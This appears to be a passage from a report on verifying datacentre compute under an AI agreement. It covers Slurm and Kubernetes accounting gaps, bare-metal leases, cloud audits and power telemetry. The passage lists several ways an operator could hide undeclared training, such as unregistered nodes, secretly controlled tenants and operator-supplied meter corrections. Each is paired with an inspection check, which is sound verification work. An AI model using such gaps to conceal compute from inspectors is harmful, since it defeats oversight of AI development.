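The opposite case, activity without an allocation, matters more for completeness, but it can be legitimate. Technicians run new or repaired nodes at full load to see whether they fail, and do the same after trying out new firmware, the low-level software stored in the hardware. Administrators also log in directly to investigate faults, since a faulty node may be unable to accept a test job.

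Some of this work uses a lot of compute. At the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) near Chicago, teams stress-tested the Aurora supercomputer and ran early scientific programs on it throughout 2024, before it entered normal service. At the invented site, three hours of full-load testing on the listed nodes takes 29,760 active accelerator-hours. If technicians start those tests by hand instead of submitting them as jobs, this legitimate work alone exceeds the monthly allowance for undeclared computing.

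### Other records of maintenance work

Such work should leave traces outside the job log. A repair ticket lists the fault, the people who worked on it and the dates. Login records show who connected to the node and for how long. Process accounting, the operating system's optional record of each program it runs, shows what they started. Niflheim describes a similar feature for GPUs in Nvidia's driver, which lists each process with its running time, GPU activity and memory use once an administrator switches it on. Node health reports add test results, error counts and temperatures.

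Suppose administrators drain a node with eight accelerators for six days, which makes 1,152 accelerator-hours of down time. The ticket describes memory errors on one accelerator and a replacement board on the fifth day. The login records show a technician connecting that afternoon, and the GPU records show a test program running on all eight accelerators for 20 hours, which explains 160 active accelerator-hours. The other 992 should have been inactive. If the health reports show hot chips on the second day, the repair can't explain them.

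The operator controls all these records and could invent a ticket as easily as a job entry, but making them all agree is harder, and other parties hold some copies. The supplier of the replacement board has its own paperwork, and users also receive notices of planned maintenance. OLCF, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility in Tennessee, counts an outage as scheduled only if users had at least 24 hours' notice, and requires 72 hours for regular maintenance. If an operator claims that the whole site was under maintenance one weekend, inspectors can ask several users when they heard about it.

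Users may have been running jobs during hours recorded as maintenance. According to a notice in ACCESS's *System and Infrastructure Status News*, a notice board for American research computing, jobs in a special reservation on one system could run during a day of file-system maintenance if they did not need the affected files. Inspectors should ask which part of the site was under maintenance, since work on storage or cooling need not stop every accelerator.

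### Tying logins to jobs

Ordinary users have less reason than technicians to work outside a job. Slurm comes with a control called pam_slurm_adopt for logins over SSH, the usual way of connecting to a remote machine. When someone tries to connect to a node, the control checks whether they have a job running there and refuses the connection if they don't. If they do, according to Slurm's documentation, it "adopts" the session into the job, so the session's programs count towards the job and stop when it ends.

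A site can run Slurm without this control. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, tells customers that its Slurm product does not set up the control for them and that, from version 8.0, nodes accept direct logins by default. Until the customer sets it up, anyone with a login key can start work on any node, and the accounting does not record that work.

A cluster may be only partly protected against work outside the scheduler. In a message to Slurm's mailing list, Ratnasamy (2026) described a cluster that blocked users from logging in to nodes where they had no job. But users with a job could log in to its node and use more than the job's share. Ratnasamy had requested 2 gigabytes of memory and filled 4 from a second session, which stayed open after the job ended. On such a cluster, a user could request one accelerator on an eight-accelerator node through a logged job and use the other seven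 from a separate login.

Inspectors can test this in a few minutes with an ordinary user account. They first try to log in to a node where they have no job running, which should fail. Then they start a small job, log in to its node, and launch a harmless program that tries to reach an accelerator outside the job's share. Finally, they end the job to see whether the program stops. The test does not cover administrators, whom sites normally exempt because they have to reach broken nodes. An agreement could require a ticket number for every administrator login and an immediate copy of the login record to a server that the node's administrators do not control.

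### Errors that look like gaps

A scheduler's reports can disagree even when nobody works outside it. Hafez (2025), in *Slurm Reporting Difference between sreport and sacct*, used two commands to check one project's GPU use from 1 to 5 April 2025. The summary command, sreport, reported 178 GPU-hours for the whole project. The other command, sacct, listed several individual jobs, and the first alone had held eight GPUs for 213,480 seconds, or 474.4 GPU-hours.

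Another member of the list, Steen Lysgaard, suggested that sacct was counting time outside the requested period. The command's manual, SchedMD's *sacct*, describes a "truncate" option that cuts each job off at the edges of the period. Without it, sacct counts the whole length of any job that was running at midnight on 1 April, including the hours in March. If the 178 figure is right, at most 22 of the first job's 59 hours fell inside the period. The option removed most of the discrepancies, but no one in the thread explains the rest. Manisha (2024) had reported the same kind of mismatch to SchedMD the previous October, in *There is a significant discrepancy in the results produced*.

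Another message in Hafez's thread shows how the other columns can help find errors. Paul Raines had a report for January to April 2025 with 15,310,868 allocated GPU-minutes, while his four monthly reports added up to 18,477,815. The February report almost certainly began on 1 January, so the monthly sum counted January twice. That report has nearly twice the total time of any other month, and the down time for February, March and April adds up to exactly the four-month figure of 451,198 minutes, even though January had another 324,071 of its own. Raines assumed that the monthly figures included time from neighbouring months, but multiplying the number of GPUs by the minutes in each month would have made the mistake obvious.

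When a crash keeps Slurm's database from receiving a job's end time, the job stays open in the records and keeps adding hours after its programs have stopped. Administrators call these runaway jobs and can list them with a command given in Niflheim. A 32-node job that crashed on day 10 and stayed open until day 30 would add 122,880 false hours to the allocated accelerator-hours. Inspectors should correct these records before making any comparisons, because the false hours could hide real unlogged work on the same nodes. One sign of a runaway job is a later job that occupies the same accelerators while the first still appears to be running.

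Records can also disappear. According to Slurm's *Accounting and Resource Limits*, the controller queues records while the database is down, but drops new ones if the queue fills up. Sites can also delete old records automatically, with or without archiving them. Missing job numbers may reveal lost entries, since Slurm normally numbers jobs in order. An honest operator could explain a block of missing numbers with the database's fault records for that day. Deletion is easier to prevent, because inspectors can receive a copy of the records every night.

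Counting nodes instead of accelerators overstates usage when jobs share a node. If two jobs each use four accelerators on an eight-accelerator node for a day, counting the whole node for each job gives 384 accelerator-hours, when the node has only 192. Crediting a job with accelerators it doesn't hold is more useful to a violator. If a job holds two accelerators and an inspector credits it with the whole node, activity on the other six appears to belong to that job. Time on a faulty accelerator can also be counted twice. If administrators drain the accelerator while a job still holds it, SchedMD's Slurm scheduler counts its time as both allocated and down until the job ends.

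Clocks add smaller errors. If the scheduler's clock runs two minutes fast, a job on 1,000 accelerators will seem active for two minutes before it started, which leaves 33 accelerator-hours unexplained. The same shift will appear at the start of every job, so inspectors can measure it and correct for it. Cochard and Simon found 116 jobs with start times up to an hour before the jobs were eligible to run, and attributed them to a reporting bug. Time zone differences matter more. If a month begins an hour earlier in one record than in another, that can shift up to 9,920 accelerator-hours at the invented site, a third of the monthly allowance.

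### Normal rates of downtime and idleness

The US Department of Energy's computing facilities publish yearly figures on three measures that show how much non-job time is ordinary. Overall availability is the share of all time when users could use the machine. Scheduled availability excludes planned outages, so it mainly reflects breakdowns. Utilization is the share of the available time that jobs used. The figures below come from the 2024 assessments by OLCF and ALCF, and the last column is overall availability multiplied by utilization.

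| Machine and period | Scheduled availability | Overall availability | Utilization | Share of all time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, 2024 | 99.81% | 98.49% | 86.66% | 85% |
| Summit, 24 January to 15 November 2024 | 98.92% | 98.53% | 73.34% | 72% |
| Polaris, 2023 | 99.2% | 93.8% | 81.1% | 76% |
| Polaris, 2024 | 99.6% | 97.7% | 94.7% | 93% |

Outages account for little of the unused time. Frontier's two availability figures imply about 116 hours of planned outages and 16 hours of unplanned ones in 2024, together 1.5% of the year. Another 13% of the year's capacity was available but not used by jobs. Summit lost more time to breakdowns than to planned outages, and OLCF blames the breakdowns largely on a new file system.

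At the 2024 rates, the invented site's listed nodes would spend between 530,000 and 2.0 million accelerator-hours a month without a job, so its 922,400 would not stand out. The rates come from scientific machines, and an AI company may keep its chips busier. But they also vary a lot from year to year. Polaris's utilization rose by 13.6 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, and ALCF regards anything above 80% as generally acceptable. An operator could use 29,000 of the invented site's idle hours, less than 6% of them, for undeclared work, and no comparison with other sites could reveal it.

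The percentages also depend on which jobs and machines they cover. Both facilities count staff and vendor jobs towards utilization. OLCF's breakdown of Frontier's use by its three main programmes leaves out other work and falls 3.5 million node-hours short of the total used. The equivalent table for Summit contains an arithmetic error, giving a total of 29.9 million node-hours for entries that add up to 21.5 million. Polaris has 560 nodes, including 56 for on-demand work and eight for debugging. Its main programmes used 85% of the hours that all 560 could have supplied in 2024. Inspectors should ask for the hours behind every percentage and the list of machines it covers.

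Dated explanations are more useful than yearly rates for checking particular hours. ALCF lists Polaris's main outages, including a management software upgrade from 23 to 25 April and a file system replacement on 9 and 10 September. An inspector could check the upgrade against the software's installation records and the file system replacement against the delivery papers for the new storage.

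## Bare-metal reservations and second schedulers

Operators often hand working nodes to a manager other than the declared scheduler, for ordinary reasons. Cloud companies rent out whole servers, and many large sites run one system for training jobs and another for customer-facing services. The other manager may keep good records, but an inspector who holds only the declared scheduler's log will see those nodes as reserved or powered down, or won't see them at all. The inspector has to find out which manager controlled each node in each hour, and then get that manager's records.

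### What an operator can see of a lease

In a bare-metal reservation, the operator gives a tenant whole servers on which to install and run its own software. In a maintenance reservation, the operator's staff keep control of the nodes. *Isambard-AI* (2024) describes a British supercomputer where tenants control both their bare-metal nodes and the software configuration. A tenant with many users normally installs a scheduler to share the nodes among them.

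Suppose the operator of the invented site leases 100 nodes to another company for all 30 days. That one lease covers 100 × 8 × 720 = 576,000 accelerator-hours, or 8% of the site's total. Slurm's utilization report would show those hours as allocated time under an ordinary reservation, but would omit them if the operator took the nodes off Slurm's list. Either way, the lease is about 20 times the site's monthly allowance of 29,000 hours. At 40% utilization, the leased hours are enough for 8.2 × 10²³ operations.

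Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, sorted the data that companies renting out computing can collect about their customers. For a bare-metal lease, their categories divide roughly like this:

| Information | Who holds it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lease and invoices | Operator | The customer, the number and type of nodes, the dates |
| Power use | Operator, from meters outside the servers | When the nodes worked hard |
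| Network volume | Operator, from the switches | How much data moved between nodes and off the site |
| Activity of each accelerator | Mostly the tenant | How busy each chip was |
| Jobs | The tenant's scheduler | Which users ran programs, on which nodes and when |
| Code and data | Tenant | What the programs computed |

Accelerator activity is the uncertain row in the table. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in 2023 and 2024 that they often collect readings from individual nodes as well as whole clusters. But these readings usually require software on the node or in a layer beneath the customer's system, and a bare-metal tenant controls the node's software and can remove any monitoring tools.

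The tenant's log would break the single line into individual jobs, but it can be as incomplete as the operator's, so the inspector would have to check the tenant's idle, failed and maintenance hours as well.

### Several schedulers under one control system

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running online services across many machines, can have several schedulers at once. Its unit of work is the pod, one or more programs that run together on a node. A central API server keeps the list of pods, a scheduler chooses a node for each, and an agent on that node, the kubelet, starts the pod.

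According to Kubernetes' *Configure Multiple Schedulers*, every pod's description has a field for the scheduler that should place it, and the default scheduler places the pod if the field is empty. If the field names a scheduler that isn't running, the pod waits indefinitely. The event log records each placement.

This arrangement leaves a common record because all the schedulers work from the same API server. An inspector should ask for every pod on the site's nodes, not just those the declared scheduler placed. The request has to come early because Kubernetes deletes events after an hour by default and eventually removes finished pods from the list. The operator needs to copy event and pod records to permanent storage as they appear.

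### One scheduler inside another's allocation

A scheduler can also run inside nodes that another system has assigned to it. NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm* describes clusters with over 8,000 GPUs on which Slurm runs as a set of pods. Each node has one worker pod, and Slurm starts its jobs inside those pods. Kubernetes therefore records a pod that may hold a node for weeks, while Slurm accounts for every job and every step within a job, according to SchedMD's *Kubernetes Operator for Slurm Clusters*. The two systems also exchange node states, so if an administrator drains a node in Kubernetes, the drain and its stated reason appear in Slurm.

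The inspector needs both records but must not add them together, because that would count the same hours twice. A worker pod that holds a node all month reserves all 5,760 of the node's accelerator-hours. If the Slurm jobs inside the pod use 5,000 of those hours, adding the two records gives 10,760.

*Running Cloud-native Workloads on HPC with High-Performance Kubernetes* (2024) presents the reverse arrangement, a system that runs Kubernetes inside Slurm and turns each Kubernetes workload into a Slurm script. Its designers wanted Slurm to make all the decisions about resources, so each workload appears in Slurm's queue, and Slurm's log is enough to account for work submitted this way.

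Pilot jobs are less transparent. A pilot job receives nodes from the scheduler like any other job, then fetches tasks from a separate queue and runs them one after another. The French physics centre studied by Cochard and Simon lets pilot jobs run for up to 90 days, while most of its other jobs are limited to seven. Its pilots are light programs that manage other jobs, and they all run on one machine without GPUs. But if a pilot held 32 of the invented site's nodes for the month, the log would have one entry of 184,320 accelerator-hours, and only the pilot's own queue would show the tasks.

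The log still includes all of a pilot job's hours, but the inspector may not be able to tell whether they went to training or inference. If a rule treats the two differently, the operator should have to keep the task queue's records for as long as it keeps the job log.

### Separate systems that divide or exchange nodes

The records are most likely to disagree when each manager has its own control system. Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, has 10,752 accelerators in its main group of nodes, slightly more than the invented site. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the centre divides the machine into separate platforms for different research communities. Staff move a node to another platform by changing its label and reconfiguring it. During the training of Apertus, an open language model, they did this by hand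 to gain extra capacity and meet release deadlines. An inspector who had relied on the platform's earlier node list would have missed the added nodes.

The new manager does not have to run on the same machine. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes Alps nodes that join a Kubernetes cluster whose control software runs on virtual machines elsewhere. Staff first have to define a cluster on Alps and connect its network to the virtual machines, and inspectors can look for these configuration changes.

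NVIDIA's *Adding and Removing Nodes from Run:ai or Slurm* describes a similar way to move nodes between Slurm and Run:ai, a Kubernetes-based manager. An administrator changes the node's category in the provisioning system, which installs software on the nodes, and then reboots the node. For a move to Run:ai, the administrator then runs a script that prints a timed line for each step. Slurm automatically drops the node from its partitions. The records of the node's departure and arrival are therefore in different systems, and someone has to combine them.

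Slurm can also keep listing a node after its capacity has gone elsewhere. *Moving capacity between training and inference workloads*, a guide from the cloud company Nebius, tells customers to power down a Slurm node with the reason "move capacity to inference" and then enlarge their inference group by the same number of nodes. The node stays on Slurm's list while the accelerators serve another system, so "powered down" here does not mean "switched off". Because customers move a quantity of capacity rather than a specific machine, the new inference node may be different hardware. The move may also happen later than the command, because Slurm can still run queued jobs on the node before powering it down.

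Several Slurm clusters, each with its own controller, can report to one accounting database. SchedMD's *Multi-Cluster Operation* gives a command that lists these clusters. But Nielsen (2023), in *Several slurmdbds against one mysql server?*, quotes another administrator's explanation that Slurm keeps each cluster's detailed accounts in separate tables. An extract from one cluster's tables would be authentic and look complete but omit all the other clusters.

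SchedMD's *Slurm Bridge* describes a way to put both Slurm and Kubernetes work in Slurm's log. For selected Kubernetes workloads, the software creates a matching job in Slurm, Slurm chooses the nodes, and the kubelet starts the pods. According to SchedMD's design documents, the software redirects only pods in namespaces (named divisions of a Kubernetes cluster) that the administrator has chosen. It also reserves a whole node for every pod, so a pod that uses one accelerator on an eight-accelerator node for a day has 192 allocated accelerator-hours, of which 168 belong to accelerators that should be idle.

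| Arrangement | Common record? | What to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Several schedulers in one Kubernetes cluster | Yes | All pods and placement events |
| Slurm inside Kubernetes | Node states only | Worker pods from Kubernetes, jobs from Slurm |
| Kubernetes inside Slurm, with each workload translated | Yes | Slurm's job log |
| Pilot jobs | Hours, but not tasks | Job log and task queue |
| Slurm Bridge | For chosen namespaces | Slurm's job log and all other pods |
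| Several Slurm clusters with one database | Yes, in separate tables | Every cluster's tables |
| Separate managers that exchange nodes | No | Both sets of records and every handover |
| Bare-metal lease | No | The lease and the tenant's job log |

### Work that starts without a scheduler

A node's agent can start work that no scheduler has placed. Kubernetes' *Static Pods* (2026) describes pods that the kubelet on one node manages directly, without the API server observing them. Their main use is to run the central components of Kubernetes, which have to start before there is an API server. The kubelet tries to create a "mirror" of each static pod on the API server, with a label that identifies it. Anyone who can read the pod list can then see the pod, but deleting the mirror doesn't stop the static pod.

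The mirror helps an inspector, but its absence proves little. The kubelet may fail to create it, and Kubernetes' *Running Kubelet in Standalone Mode* shows that the kubelet can run without any central system, including in production. The pod then has no shared list to appear on. Ordinary operating systems can also start programs at boot or at set times. Such work leaves its traces on the node itself, in its configuration files and its list of running programs, so the operator's declaration should also include the agents that start it.

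### The register and the handover record

Inspectors should require a register of every system that can start work on the site's accelerators. For each system, the operator should list the nodes it can reach, who administers it, the dates it was in use, where it stores its records and whether it runs inside another system. The register should include tenants' schedulers and any node agents that can start programs by themselves.

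The register is also a declaration and may be incomplete. It can be checked against the provisioning system, because a node often has to pass through that system to change managers. The provisioning system's labels or categories should match the register. The software on the nodes provides another check. SchedMD's *Slinky Slurm Bridge* explains that Kubernetes manages its nodes through the kubelet and Slurm through an agent called slurmd. A node with both can take work from either system, so if the register lists only Slurm for that node, the operator should explain why it also has a kubelet.

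Every node in the inventory should have a manager in every hour. The ten unregistered nodes at the invented site would fail this test unless the operator could name another system that managed them and produce its records.

When a node changes manager, the operator should write a handover record with:

- the node's serial number, since its name may change;
- the old and new managers;
- the time the last work under the old manager ended;
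- the times the node left one manager and joined the other;
- the person who ordered the move, and the reason.

The inspector then lists each node's intervals in order of time. If one interval ends before the next begins, there is a hole. If it ends after the next begins, they overlap. Suppose one node moves from Slurm to Kubernetes on day 12:

| Period | Manager | Hours | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
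| Day 1, 00:00 to day 12, 08:00 | Slurm | 272 | 2,176 |
| Day 12, 08:00 to 14:00 | None recorded | 6 | 48 |
| Day 12, 14:00 to the end of day 30 | Kubernetes | 442 | 3,536 |
| Whole month | | 720 | 5,760 |

The six-hour gap contains 48 installed accelerator-hours. A reboot should take much less time, and the joining steps in NVIDIA's sample output take about five seconds. Technicians may have reinstalled the software and tested the node at full load, or the node may have sat idle until someone had time to deal with it. The provisioning log and a repair ticket may explain the gap, and power readings can show whether the accelerators were in use.

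One such gap hardly matters, but if 20 nodes a day changed manager with the same delay, the gaps would total 28,800 accelerator-hours in a month, nearly all of the allowance for undeclared work.

Overlaps also need checking, because they can hide gaps in the site's total. If neither manager records a node for six hours but both record another node for the same period, the 48 accelerator-hours counted twice offset the 48 that are missing. The total is then correct even though both nodes' records are wrong. Overlap is expected when one system runs inside another. If Slurm runs in a Kubernetes pod, for example, both should record the node, so the register has to record nesting.

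### When the tenant is a third party

An honest operator may be unable to hand over a tenant's job log. The scheduler belongs to the tenant, and its records can reveal who works on what, how large the tenant's training runs are and when they finish. Heim and colleagues write that cloud companies access customers' data without permission only to keep the cluster healthy or when the law compels it. They also consider direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable as a means of verification.

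A job log is less sensitive than code, and inspectors need only part of it to account for hours. Cochard and Simon published the French centre's job records after replacing the names of users, groups and machines with codes. A tenant could do the same for inspectors, as long as they could still match the machine codes to the inventory. The tenant could send them the records directly so that the operator never saw them. The size and timing of large runs would still be visible, and a company might reasonably object to showing those to inspectors from a rival state.

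The duty to keep and disclose these records has to be in the lease from the start, because an operator can't easily impose it on a tenant later. Heim and colleagues also discuss confidential computing, in which protected parts of a chip let a customer prove one fact about a workload without revealing the rest. In 2024 nobody had fully validated the method for this purpose in production.

If the tenant refuses, the inspector can treat the whole lease as possible training. This is safe but harsh on the tenant, since 8.2 × 10²³ operations would count as possible training even if the tenant were serving a finished model to the public. Exempting small leases would be more lenient, but five nodes leased for a month use up the site's allowance, so the exemption would need a cap on the combined total of all exempt leases.

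Inspectors should also check that the tenant is a third party. Heim and colleagues warn that an AI company might avoid rules on cloud customers by classifying its use as internal or by not identifying itself as a customer. An operator could similarly keep a log from inspectors by leasing machines to a company it secretly controls and citing confidentiality.

### Cloud provisioning audits

Proposals for auditing cloud companies address part of this problem. Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate how much computing each large customer uses, mainly to detect training runs above a reporting threshold. Providers can make a rough estimate by multiplying the rented accelerators' peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilization, or a better one from measurements such as on-chip operation counts, power draw or network traffic.

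Avellar and Grunewald turn this into a regular audit for export control. Twice a year, a provider would report each customer's total operations to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor, with billing and usage records as support. The aim is to enforce limits on how much computing foreign providers may sell to certain customers. No such limits are generally in force, and as of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective and fairly invasive.

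Their formula works like the rougher estimate but counts only active seconds. If nobody has measured utilization, the provider may use a default value, and that choice can determine whether a lease exceeds the limit. If all 800 accelerators are active throughout, assuming 50% utilization instead of 40% raises the estimate for the 100-node lease to 1.03 × 10²⁴ operations, just over the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues proposed for training.

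In the audit's consistency check, the provider adds up a customer's jobs and compares the total with the accelerator-hours it billed. This is useful when the provider runs the scheduler, because the job log and the invoices come from different systems. For a bare-metal lease, the provider has no jobs to add up. If it enters the lease as one job of 576,000 accelerator-hours, the figure will match the invoice because both come from the same contract.

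Customers can also divide their work among several providers. A customer who trains part of a model with one provider and the rest with another may stay below the threshold for total operations at each. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Heim and colleagues also want providers to estimate how fast a customer can compute, because the speed available to such a customer would still be noticeable.

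The larger gap for inspectors under an AI agreement is the operator's own work. Avellar and Grunewald's audit goes customer by customer, which suits limits on sales, but an operator doesn't have to bill itself for computing it uses. Heim and colleagues want oversight to include computing that an AI company supplies to itself. Someone inside the company would still have to record that use, and the inspector would still have to check whether the records are complete.

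Bills measured in hours are still good evidence of what a customer rented. The customer has its own copy and a reason to complain about overcharging, and Heim and colleagues consider the provider's billing data very hard for a customer to alter. The billed hours set an upper limit on the accelerator-hours the customer could have used there. They don't show how much of that time the accelerators were active, or whether the customer ran one large job or a thousand small ones. Providers may bill for reserved nodes by the day or month, in which case the invoice would be the same whether the tenant trained a model on all 100 nodes or left them idle.

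## Measuring how much the accelerators were used

Job logs, handover records and invoices show which accelerators were assigned, moved or billed for. To find out whether the accelerators were working, inspectors need telemetry, which means readings of power, activity, memory or temperature taken while the machines run. Telemetry can show fairly well whether an accelerator was active in a given hour, and an electricity meter on each server provides much of the evidence needed. Measuring how many operations the accelerator performed in that hour is much harder, and even the best published results have wide margins of error.

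### Driver readings and chip counters

Accelerators have built-in sensors. The driver, the software through which the operating system controls the chip, reports power draw, temperature and clock speed. Performance counters, small circuits that count events inside the chip, record how often the arithmetic units and the memory were busy. These counters come closer than any other source to measuring computation directly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists operation counts, memory access patterns and traffic between chips among the data they can provide.

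*PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes a faster external sensor, reports that NVIDIA's chips update their power readings about ten times a second. That is frequent enough for accounts kept in hours. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites NVIDIA documentation that gives the error as about ±5%.

Every reading passes through software that the operator administers, so an administrator could alter the values or replace the program that collects them. On a bare-metal lease, the tenant could do the same. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that trustworthy counters would need tamper-resistant read paths and monitoring firmware that can prove it is genuine, and that neither exists yet. A server's management module can also report power, but Petrie and Aarne warn that its readings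 may be easier to fake because the module sits off the main data path.

### Readings labelled with a job number

Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, show that a site can join telemetry to its job log in bulk. For 31 days they took readings every second from 756 GPUs at an academic cluster, and they matched each reading to a job using timestamps and Slurm's allocation records. The files took up 20 to 100 megabytes per server per day. At one reading per accelerator per second, the invented site would collect 26 billion readings a month, but with the same amount of data per server they would fill only 25 to 125 gigabytes a day.

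An inspector would have to adapt the method. Lei and colleagues let users opt out, and they discarded readings they could not reliably attribute to a job. Discarding those readings is sensible in a study of energy use, but an inspector would want to see them first.

The job labels on the readings come from the scheduler, so they add no independent evidence about what was using the accelerator. A reading labelled with job 4117 shows that the accelerator was busy while it was assigned to job 4117, but another program could have caused the activity.

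The study also found that in jobs of two hours or more, the GPUs were active for 61% of the time they were allocated. For 24% of the time no program was loaded on the GPU, for instance because the job was still downloading a model, and for 15% a program was loaded but did almost nothing. At that 61% rate, the 6.22 million allocated hours at the invented site would include only 3.8 million active ones, though a company's training cluster is probably busier than a university's.

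### Electricity meters from the accelerator to the site

An inspector can measure power with their own meter, without relying on the operator's software. Petrie and Aarne consider power readings difficult to falsify without physical changes to the equipment. The meter can be installed at any of several levels of the power supply. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes these levels for a Meta cluster of 83,000 GB200 accelerators. Electricity enters through main switchboards and passes through smaller switchboards to panels, each of which feeds a few racks.

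| Source of the reading | Coverage at the invented site | Time resolution | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and chip counters | One accelerator | 0.1 to 1 second | Anyone who administers the node |
| Job-labelled readings | One accelerator and the job holding it | 1 second | Administrators of the node or scheduler |
| Sensor on an accelerator's power supply | One accelerator (10,000 sensors) | Under 0.1 second | Someone who can open the server |
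| Meter on a server's power supply | Eight accelerators (1,250 meters) | About 0.1 second | Someone who can rewire the rack |
| Rack's built-in power supplies | 40 accelerators (250 racks) | One-second averages, logged every few seconds | The operator, who controls the log |
| Panel sensor | About three racks | Up to a minute | The operator, unless inspectors install it |
| Site meter | Everything, including cooling | Usually minutes | Someone with an unmetered supply |

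Accuracy is not the main obstacle. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a calibrated meter, with a stated accuracy of 0.07% plus 0.04% of the measuring range, to record the power of a server with four H100s every tenth of a second. Equipment that a data centre already has can be less accurate. Ardestani and colleagues found that the racks' built-in power supplies consistently reported more power than an oscilloscope or the panel sensors did, probably because their makers wanted to avoid under-reporting. They corrected for this by using the 70th percentile of each minute's readings. An inspector using such a correction would need to derive it herself, because one supplied by the operator could hide undeclared work.

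Baker and colleagues suggest meters on the units that distribute power to each server, with tamper-evident packaging and cameras to protect them. Measuring a single accelerator is more precise, but may require a redesigned server with a sensor between each chip and its power supply. A meter further from the chip also records the power used by processors, fans and network equipment, so someone has to estimate that share and subtract it. Wherever the meters are, inspectors have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. They can also check whether the cooling equipment removes about as much heat as the metered electricity should produce. To reassure the operator, inspectors could read the meters only on site and under supervision, and let the owner examine a random sample of the meters for unauthorised functions.

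The site meter is too coarse to detect undeclared work on the scale of the monthly allowance, as it was for a few unregistered nodes. The allowance of 29,000 active hours would add about 18 megawatt-hours, or 0.4% of what the accelerators could use in their allocated hours alone. Meta's planners set aside about a tenth of each main switchboard's power for cooling, and that share rises in hot weather.

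### When an accelerator counts as active

An accelerator draws some power even when idle, so inspectors need to know how much idle and busy chips draw. Vercellino and colleagues measured 72.5 watts for an idle H100 and about 695 watts for one running Linpack, a standard test that solves large systems of equations. The gap is wide enough that a 5% error in the meter reading hardly affects whether an hour counts as active.

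Lei and colleagues found that chips with a program loaded but nothing to do keep drawing an intermediate amount of power, well above idle, probably because the chip keeps its clock speed high so that it can resume quickly. In one test, the power stayed up for the full 34 minutes they waited. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) reports power measurements for the newest chips under several kinds of AI work.

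| Accelerator | No program loaded | Program loaded, little or no activity | Heaviest load measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 63 W | 73 to 96 W | | Kimpson and colleagues |
| L40S | 35 W | 110 W | | Lei and colleagues |
| H100 | 72.5 W | | 695 W | Vercellino and colleagues |
| B200 | | about 218 W | 970 W | Lei and colleagues; Zand and colleagues |
| B300 | | | 1,045 W | Zand and colleagues |

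A B300 running one image-recognition model averaged only about 400 watts, so a recent chip drawing 300 watts could be doing light work or none. But if the job log lists a node as idle while its accelerators draw as much power as loaded chips, someone is running a program on them, and the operator should be able to name it.

Chip counters can settle some of these cases. Lei and colleagues classed a GPU as inactive when its arithmetic and memory units were each less than 5% busy and its communication links carried less than 1 gigabyte a second. The 5% cut-off is too high for the invented site. Over the 922,400 hours that the scheduler did not allocate, activity just under 5% would add up to the equivalent of 46,000 fully active hours. That is well above the allowance, so the cut-off would have to be about 3%.

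### Model and hardware utilization

An accelerator's active time alone does not show how much it computed. Baker and colleagues note that utilization ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the software.

There are also two ways to calculate utilization. Model utilization (MFU, for model FLOP utilization) counts only the operations that training or inference requires, each once. Hardware utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chip performs, including recomputation. If a chip runs at 60% of its peak speed and a third of its operations are recomputation, its HFU is 60% and its MFU is 40%. The ratio of HFU to MFU is 1.5, as in the earlier example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

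Baker and colleagues set out three ways to compare declared work with measured use, which they call options A, B and C. For all three, they assume that inspectors have checked the declared operations separately, for example by re-running part of the work.

### Option A: hours from declared operations

In option A, the inspector counts active accelerator-hours with meters. She then works out how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

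hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × model utilization)

Suppose the invented site's operator declares 5 × 10²⁴ operations for the month. An H100 can perform at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour at 16-bit precision.

| Assumed model utilization | Active hours explained |
|---|---|
| 40% | 3.51 million |
| 50% | 2.81 million |

Choosing one ordinary value over the other changes the result by 0.70 million hours, which is almost a tenth of the site's installed hours and 24 times the monthly allowance. Both rows use the same declaration and meter readings, so none of the difference comes from measurement error.

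Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable utilization from similar work on similar clusters, or from a theoretical model of the hardware. Either estimate can be far off for new hardware. Zand and colleagues found that one network processed images less than a fifth as fast on the B300 as on the older B200. They suspect immature software or the overhead of launching many small operations, but could not tell which from their data. An honest operator with such a workload would fail a test based on the chip's usual efficiency. Baker and colleagues propose giving operators technical help to reach the assumed level, with compensation if needed. That would not help a service that deliberately runs its chips below full speed to give users quick replies.

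Matching active hours directly to the log is a better way to find unlogged work. If an accelerator was busy from 14:00 to 15:00 on day 9, and no logged job or documented test covers that hour, the hour is unexplained whatever the chip's utilization was. Clock errors and borderline readings still cause mistakes, but this method doesn't require guessing how efficient the software was.

However, matching logged hours to metered hours can't show what a job did with its time. If the log has one training job with 3.51 million active hours and the engineers reached 50% utilization, 0.70 million of those hours could have been used for something else, even though all of them match the meter readings. At the same efficiency, that is 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a whole training run of the size that Scher and colleagues would ban.

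### Option B: operations from electricity

Option B estimates operations from power. Every operation uses energy, so the inspector multiplies the power reading at each moment by the number of operations that the chip gets from a joule, and adds up the results over the period:

total operations = ∫ *P*(*t*) × *E*(*M*(*t*)) d*t*

*P* is the power in watts and *E* is the number of operations per joule. *M* stands for the measurements from which she estimates *E*, such as temperature and the condition of the hardware. The operations that the declaration can explain are:

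operations explained = declared operations × (hardware utilization ÷ model utilization)

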